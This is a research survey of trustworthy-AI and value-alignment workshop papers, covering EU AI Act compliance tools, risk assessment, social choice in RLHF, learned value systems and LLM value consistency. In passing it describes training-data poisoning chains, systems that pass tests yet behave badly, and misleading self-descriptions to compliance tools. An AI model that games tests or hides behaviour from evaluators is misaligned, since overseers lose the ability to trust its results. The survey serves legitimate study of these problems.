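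The most important norms at TRUST-AI come from the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits some practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Small companies often lack the lawyers to work out which rules apply to them. *TAI Scan Tool*, which Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues presented at TRUST-AI in 2025, describes a program they built for these companies.

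The user first ticks boxes about prohibited and high-risk practices. If none applies, the user describes the system's role, field, type, input data and intended use. The program then finds the articles of the Act that best match the description and passes them to a language model, which gives a risk level and a list of relevant articles.

Davvetas and colleagues tested the second stage on four scenarios: live biometric identification for the police, software managing digital infrastructure (once for its provider and once for the organisation deploying it), and characters in a video game. The program gave the right risk level in all four. But four is a very small number of cases, two concern the same software, and the researchers wrote all four with the Act's categories in mind.

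In both high-risk cases, the program's list of articles left out Article 6, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the references did not show the user why the answer was right. The tool also relies on the developer's own description. A company that describes its product wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, can get a result that shows no problems for a system that breaks the law. Davvetas and colleagues presented the output as initial guidance and planned a fuller quantitative evaluation.

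### Managing risk

TRUST-AI received 60 submissions in its first year and accepted 37 short papers and 8 position papers (TRUST-AI, 2025). The workshop lasted a day and a half in Bologna and two days in Bremen. In 2026 the organisers accepted 22 of the 30 short papers reviewed, all 22 after revision (TRUST-AI, 2026). THEMIS 5.0, an EU project on trustworthy decision support, supported both editions.

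The organisers start from risk management, in which a company identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, adds safeguards, and repeats the exercise for as long as the system is in use. In their 2025 call for papers, they pointed out that NIST (the US standards institute) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) recommend this approach and that the AI Act promotes it.

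In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, Senior and Taylor showed how software can do part of a risk assessment. They extended their tool Spyderisk, which already covered cybersecurity, to machine learning. Taylor was one of the workshop's organisers.

A Spyderisk user draws a model of the system, including its data, software, hardware and people, and enters how reliable each component is. The program compares the model with a library of threat patterns. Each pattern specifies which components must be present for a threat to arise, what triggers it and what its consequences are. Because the consequences of one threat can trigger another, the program recalculates the likelihoods until none rises further.

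One chain of failures starts when somebody corrupts the training data. The training algorithm becomes unreliable and produces wrong model parameters, which make the model unreliable and its predictions inaccurate. Validating the model before use can break the chain if it detects the wrong parameters. This method is useful because it connects an ordinary security lapse, such as a badly protected database, with harm to somebody who receives a wrong prediction much later.

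Senior and Taylor encoded threats to accuracy and fairness but did not report a trial on a working AI system. Spyderisk can find only the kinds of threat in its library. Any checklist has the same limitation, although a library that many companies share and update should miss fewer threats than an engineer working alone.

### Passing the test and behaving badly

Some requirements for trustworthy AI have no test. In April 2025, Helmer, Stein and colleagues looked for ways to monitor large language models in use, and reported the results in *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*. They found 43 suitable metrics and 23 tools, but no metrics for three of the 11 objectives in an OECD catalogue: data governance and traceability, digital security, and environmental sustainability. Robustness had 28 metrics, while privacy had only 4.

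Nineteen of the 43 metrics came from research on using one language model to judge another's answers. Helmer and colleagues considered such judges flexible and effective, but also inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. A company that monitored everything it could measure would therefore watch some requirements closely and others hardly at all. Some of its evidence would also come from judges with the same kinds of faults as the system they were judging.

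Participants also disagreed about what they were trying to measure. In *RAI in Bologna*, three of them, Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), joked about how hard it was to agree on a vocabulary across disciplines. For *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, specialists in four fields each wrote an account of trust, and the group then compared them. The paper is a conceptual analysis, without a survey or experiment.

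The computer scientists described trust as a set of measurable properties, but acknowledged that these can conflict. For example, making a model more robust may reduce its accuracy, and privacy guarantees may make the model harder to explain. The sociologists drew on Niklas Luhmann, for whom trust is a decision to stop looking for more information and accept the risk of being let down. On this view, asking whether people trust AI in general makes little sense, because a user might trust a chatbot but not its manufacturer, or the other way round.

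The philosophers' account of trust is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of trustworthy AI. In their view, trusting someone means relying on their competence and their willingness to do as they should, at some risk to oneself. If the trusted person fails, they have betrayed the person who trusted them. A machine has no will, so it can disappoint people but cannot betray them. The philosophers therefore preferred to call a good system reliable and to keep "trust" for the people who design and deploy it.

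The legal account covered the AI Act, which treats trust as the result of removing or reducing risk. The word "trustworthy" is central to the Act's purpose but appears in only two of its articles, one of which concerns voluntary codes of conduct. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues doubted that obeying the law automatically creates trust. They thought an acceptable level of risk was at best necessary for trustworthiness, but not sufficient.

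They suggested treating trust as a "boundary concept" rather than proposing a better definition. A boundary concept is a term loose enough for people in different fields to work with while each keeps their own meaning. This is sensible for a research group but harder to apply in an audit, where the inspector and the company need to agree on what counts as a pass. The philosophers' distinction is more useful there, because an inspector can test whether a system is reliable, and a court can decide who must answer for its failures, without either having to define trust.

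The organisers had anticipated much of this criticism. Their call invited papers on how trustworthiness as an ethical idea differs from obedience to the law, and they never claimed that legal compliance was enough. In response to the lack of agreement, they said that researchers need a common understanding of how to achieve trustworthy AI in particular settings and could develop one at a workshop. To avoid relying on a fixed checklist, they proposed assessing a system's social effects and technical properties throughout its life, in the setting where people use it.

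Repeated assessment helps catch bad behaviour that early tests miss. Bank B would be caught once someone compared its refusals with applicants' later repayments elsewhere. But risk management also requires someone to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. In Spyderisk, the user, normally the company or its consultant, makes part of that decision by entering how serious each consequence would be. The people who would suffer those consequences might well enter different numbers.

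## Whose values count, and how alignment can be tested

When the people affected by an AI system disagree, somebody has to combine their judgements or choose between them. Researchers in social choice study how to do this. They held one workshop of their own at ECAI, SC4AI'24e, which Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised in Santiago in October 2024. The two-day meeting had about 40 registered participants on the eve of its opening, according to Heitzig's *Save the date 19+20 October* (2024). The call for papers covered learning from several human teachers at once, voting rules for steering AI, and formal ways to represent conflicting values. The series began in Berkeley in 2023, and SC4AI lists a 2025 edition at AAMAS and a 2026 edition in Paris.

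### Combining conflicting judgements

The three organisers had already made their case with nine co-authors in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The method assumes that everybody's choices reflect one true score for each answer, so it treats disagreement as error.

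Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a risky diet. It can refuse to answer, give the facts with a warning, or give the facts alone. Three people rank these answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Warn | Facts alone |
| Ben | Warn | Facts alone | Refuse |
| Cleo | Facts alone | Refuse | Warn |

Ana and Cleo prefer a refusal to a warning, Ana and Ben prefer a warning to the facts alone, and Ben and Cleo prefer the facts alone to a refusal. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Scores cannot form a loop, because if the first is higher than the second and the second is higher than the third, the first must also be higher than the third. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a group's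 preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle.

Training produces scores anyway. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, if data is unlimited and any answer can be given any score. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen alternative. In the diet example, all three answers win half their comparisons and tie. A fourth person who agreed with Ana would put refusal first. Later training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer.

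Conitzer and colleagues constructed an election with 23 voters in which three well-known voting rules choose three different winners. The Borda count picks C, which only four voters rank last. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first because C has the fewest first-place votes, and then picks A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle and picks B. The organisers' best argument is that developers choose a voting rule even if they never think about voting.

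The Borda count is also a questionable choice for chatbots, because near-copies of an answer can change the result and language models produce them all the time. Suppose three out of five people prefer answer A to answer B. The developers then add a paraphrase of B that everybody finds slightly worse than B. B now wins all its comparisons with the paraphrase and 40% of those with A, an average of 70%, while A wins 60% against each. B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close neighbours.

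Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because a real reward model uses the same parameters to score all answers, so changing one score affects others. The proof does not show how often it happens.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to openly choose a rule for combining people's judgments. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each request, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a program predicts how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer and combines the predictions. The rule should also discourage exaggeration. If three people honestly rate an answer at 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, and the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

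Who gets a vote is a separate, political question that experiments can't answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a representative sample or elected delegates, and note that developers have mostly recruited annotators through online work platforms. Experiments could show how much the choice of voting rule matters in practice. Researchers could ask the same people to rank many sets of answers, count the cycles, and train one model under each rule. If the models behaved almost identically, the choice of annotators would deserve more attention than the choice of rule.

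### Changing values and different groups

A vote also gives one result for everybody at one moment. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025), a position paper for VALE 2025, objects to treating values as single and fixed. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same value. Concern for the community can lead one resident to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and another to oppose it for its pollution.

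People also compromise on their values for a while and make up for it later. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and then leave the car at home at the weekend. A system that judged each trip separately would misjudge that person's values. The alignment formula of Sierra and colleagues allows for such compensation by averaging.

Tzeng and Dignum propose modelling society as many agents who reason about one another's values and negotiate, as residents, developers and planners do over a city plan. They name six groups whose values might count: users, the organisations that deploy a system, the people it affects, the majority, vulnerable groups and policymakers. Their paper is more useful as a list of what a simple model leaves out than as a design for a better one. It does not say which group's values should prevail, and it reports no experiment.

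Other researchers have tried to learn a separate value system for each group. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom chose nine times between two routes. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. Their program sorted the travellers into groups and learned how much weight each group gave each value. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

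| | Travellers | Main value and its weight | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system for everybody | 388 | Comfort, 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Three systems: largest group | 262 | Comfort, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Three systems: middle group | 88 | Time, 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Three systems: smallest group | 38 | Cost, 0.89 | 81.6% |

The single system gave time and money almost no weight, so it failed to represent about a third of the travellers. Yet the three systems together matched 84.5% of choices, less than four percentage points more than the single system. The program used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to twelve, so the results do not show how many groups there were. They may also overstate the importance of comfort, because in 28% of cases one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the program could classify either as more comfortable.

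The groups may reflect circumstances more than values. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were almost twice as common in the cost group. The same person might choose the faster option when an employer is paying and the cheaper one when going shopping. Following the same travellers across several kinds of trip would show whether they stay in their groups.

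*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences of decisions, with a separate policy for each group, and tested it in synthetic environments. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), people state how far they will move from their own position. A program connects people whose positions are close enough, and each cluster reaches its own agreement. On data from a public consultation and a European survey of values, the resulting agreements were substantially closer to people's original positions than those from methods that produce a single consensus. Some of that gain is built into the measure, because several agreements can come closer to everyone than one can.

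Separate systems suit a route planner, which can list trains differently for different passengers, but not a benefits office, which has to apply the same rules to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues add that several AI systems with different goals may conflict, so giving people separate systems may only turn disagreement between people into conflict between their systems.

### Written or learned

The train program learned its weights from behaviour but stored them as three labelled numbers, which a critic can read and dispute. At VALE 2023, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues doubted that anyone needed to write values down. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, they argued that making values explicit takes an enormous amount of work, because somebody has to define them, establish how they affect each other and connect them to countless everyday situations. Large language models pick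 up much of this from their training text.

The VALE 2023 programme lists the paper under a bolder title, *Do LLMs Show Traits of Value Awareness?*, but the published title fits the experiment better. Abbo and colleagues gave five models 20 short scenarios set in a family home, such as a guest asking about the family's finances, and asked the models what they would do. Each model answered three times, and three people answered the same questions. In June 2023 the researchers recruited 300 raters and kept the 222 who passed a control question. These raters scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how much sense each made and how much they agreed with it.

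GPT-4 averaged 9.00 for sense and 8.19 for agreement, and GPT-3 averaged 8.55 and 7.93. Both models and Google's PaLM-2 did about as well as the human respondents, while LLaMA-2 and BLOOM did worse. GPT-4 politely declined to discuss the family's finances, whereas one LLaMA-2 answer was to slap the guest on the nose. Raters found it hard to tell human answers from machine answers and sometimes preferred the machine answers.

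This result was striking in 2023, but it measured whether people agreed with a sentence, not whether a model would act on it or whether anything like a value had produced it. Three people are also a weak basis for a human standard. Abbo and colleagues acknowledged that a model's explanation of its answer is not a true account of the calculations behind it. Steels wanted explicit values largely to make such an account possible, so a purely learned system lacks one of the main benefits he hoped for.

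*Vision Language Models as Values Detectors* (2025), a follow-up using images of homes, had less encouraging results. It reports a noticeable gap between models and people in picking out what matters in the images, and even the best model scored low.

Another VALE 2023 paper, *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024), compared three methods of recognising values in text. It used 16,123 Reddit comments that people had labelled with five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first method asked GPT-3 which concerns a comment expressed. The second used a smaller model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "This text conveys the moral values of fairness" follows from the comment. The third trained classifiers on labelled comments from one subject area and tested them on others.

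The trained classifiers did remarkably well on unfamiliar subjects, where Bulla and colleagues had expected them to do badly, and set a new record on the collection. The smaller model was also competitive with GPT-3, so detecting moral language did not require the largest model available at the time. This skill is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since a program can recognise an appeal to loyalty without valuing loyalty itself.

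Developers have since replaced these models, and researchers now ask whether newer ones apply values consistently. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. Most of the models took the main test, which used 158 written principles. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short exchanges, some that followed it and some that broke it. The researchers then cleared the instructions and asked the same model to judge each exchange. GPT-5.1's judgments matched its original labels more than 99% of the time in both Chinese and English. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, they matched only 71% of the time, compared with 99% for another version that reasons at length before answering.

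Wu and colleagues checked 200 disagreements from across the test and attributed 82% to exchanges that did not match their intended label, and only 15% to a wrong judgement afterwards. The low score therefore does not mean that the model changed its values 29% of the time. High scores can also be misleading. A smaller Qwen3 model scored 93%, but only 9% of its exchanges broke a principle, when about half should have. Its score fell to 68% once the researchers gave equal weight to exchanges that broke a principle and those that did not.

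Strong models therefore apply a written principle consistently in clear cases, but ambiguous cases are harder. A model from the Doubao family recognised 99.8% of violations in a set of clear cases and 72.7% in a set of 710 difficult ones, although the correct answers for the difficult set came from agreement among three models, not from people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and concludes that language models have an intrinsic value system with a measurable structure. Even if that is right, a stable structure could contain bad values, which is why Wu and colleagues keep consistency separate from correctness.

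Current practice mixes the two approaches. In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to criticise and compare answers, which then serve as training material. This makes the principles explicit, but not what the trained model learned from them. Researchers could help settle the dispute by giving a value-aware system and a trained language model the same household tasks, changing one value halfway through, and measuring how quickly and completely each changes its behaviour. The VALE studies described here each tested only one kind of system, so they cannot show which is easier to correct.

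### Checking a system that learns

Any such comparison needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad. VeriLearn's organisers drew on software engineering, where verification means establishing that a program meets its requirements. According to ECAI 2023, they asked how to combine verification techniques with machine learning, what the limits of verification are, and how far procedural safeguards and accountability could make up for those limits. AREA, a workshop held the same day, dealt with verifying autonomous robots.

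Verification can give stronger assurance than testing. For example, if a bank requires that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, a tester can try a million applicants and still miss one for whom the rule fails. A verifier looks for a counterexample or a proof that covers every possible applicant. If the model adds up points for income, savings and debt, the proof only has to show that more income never means fewer points. In a large neural network, income affects the result through millions of interacting numbers, and a complete proof may be infeasible.

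A proof is also useful only if the requirement it proves is the right one. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which checks that designers have built the intended values into the system correctly, from validation, which checks that the system's decisions match what people value. In the drought simulation, a system proven to keep equity above its limit would pass verification, but it would fail validation if it left a village without water.

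Tzeng and Dignum add that a system can pass both checks and fail later, because real life produces situations that the tests did not anticipate and values change after testing. They expect that validating a system in the real world could take several years. This is a good reason to keep checking systems after release, as the TRUST-AI organisers recommend, but it does not help anyone who must decide soon whether to release one.

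Asking people which answers they prefer seems an obvious way round the problem. But such votes show only which answer people prefer, and leave out how much they care. Take two groups of three people who rate answers A and B from 0 to 10:

| | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Vote | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 10 | A wins 2–1 | 12 | 20 |
| Group 2 | 10, 10, 5 | 0, 0, 6 | A wins 2–1 | 25 | 6 |

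Both groups vote the same way, but answer B is much better for the first group and answer A is much better for the second. A chatbot that always gave answer A would pass the same test in both groups. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons can be enough to recover the missing information, and that the time people take to decide also provides some of it. Better questions would improve both training and testing.

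The evaluation workshops of 2016, 2020 and 2022 dealt mainly with measuring abilities and progress. Testing alignment is a different task, because a system may correctly identify what people want and still do something else. Aviation offers a closer model. At AISafety 2024, a later edition of the workshop that met in Vienna in 2022, Konstantin Dmitriev gave a keynote on the rules for machine learning in aircraft, with a case study that followed certification from start to finish. But aircraft engineers can usually agree on what counts as a failure, while Ana, Ben and Cleo could not agree on what a chatbot should say about a diet.

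Researchers can still check whether a test works. They could publish systems' scores before release, record complaints, corrections and harm over the following years, and see whether systems with better scores had fewer of these problems. The records would also have to show results separately for each group.
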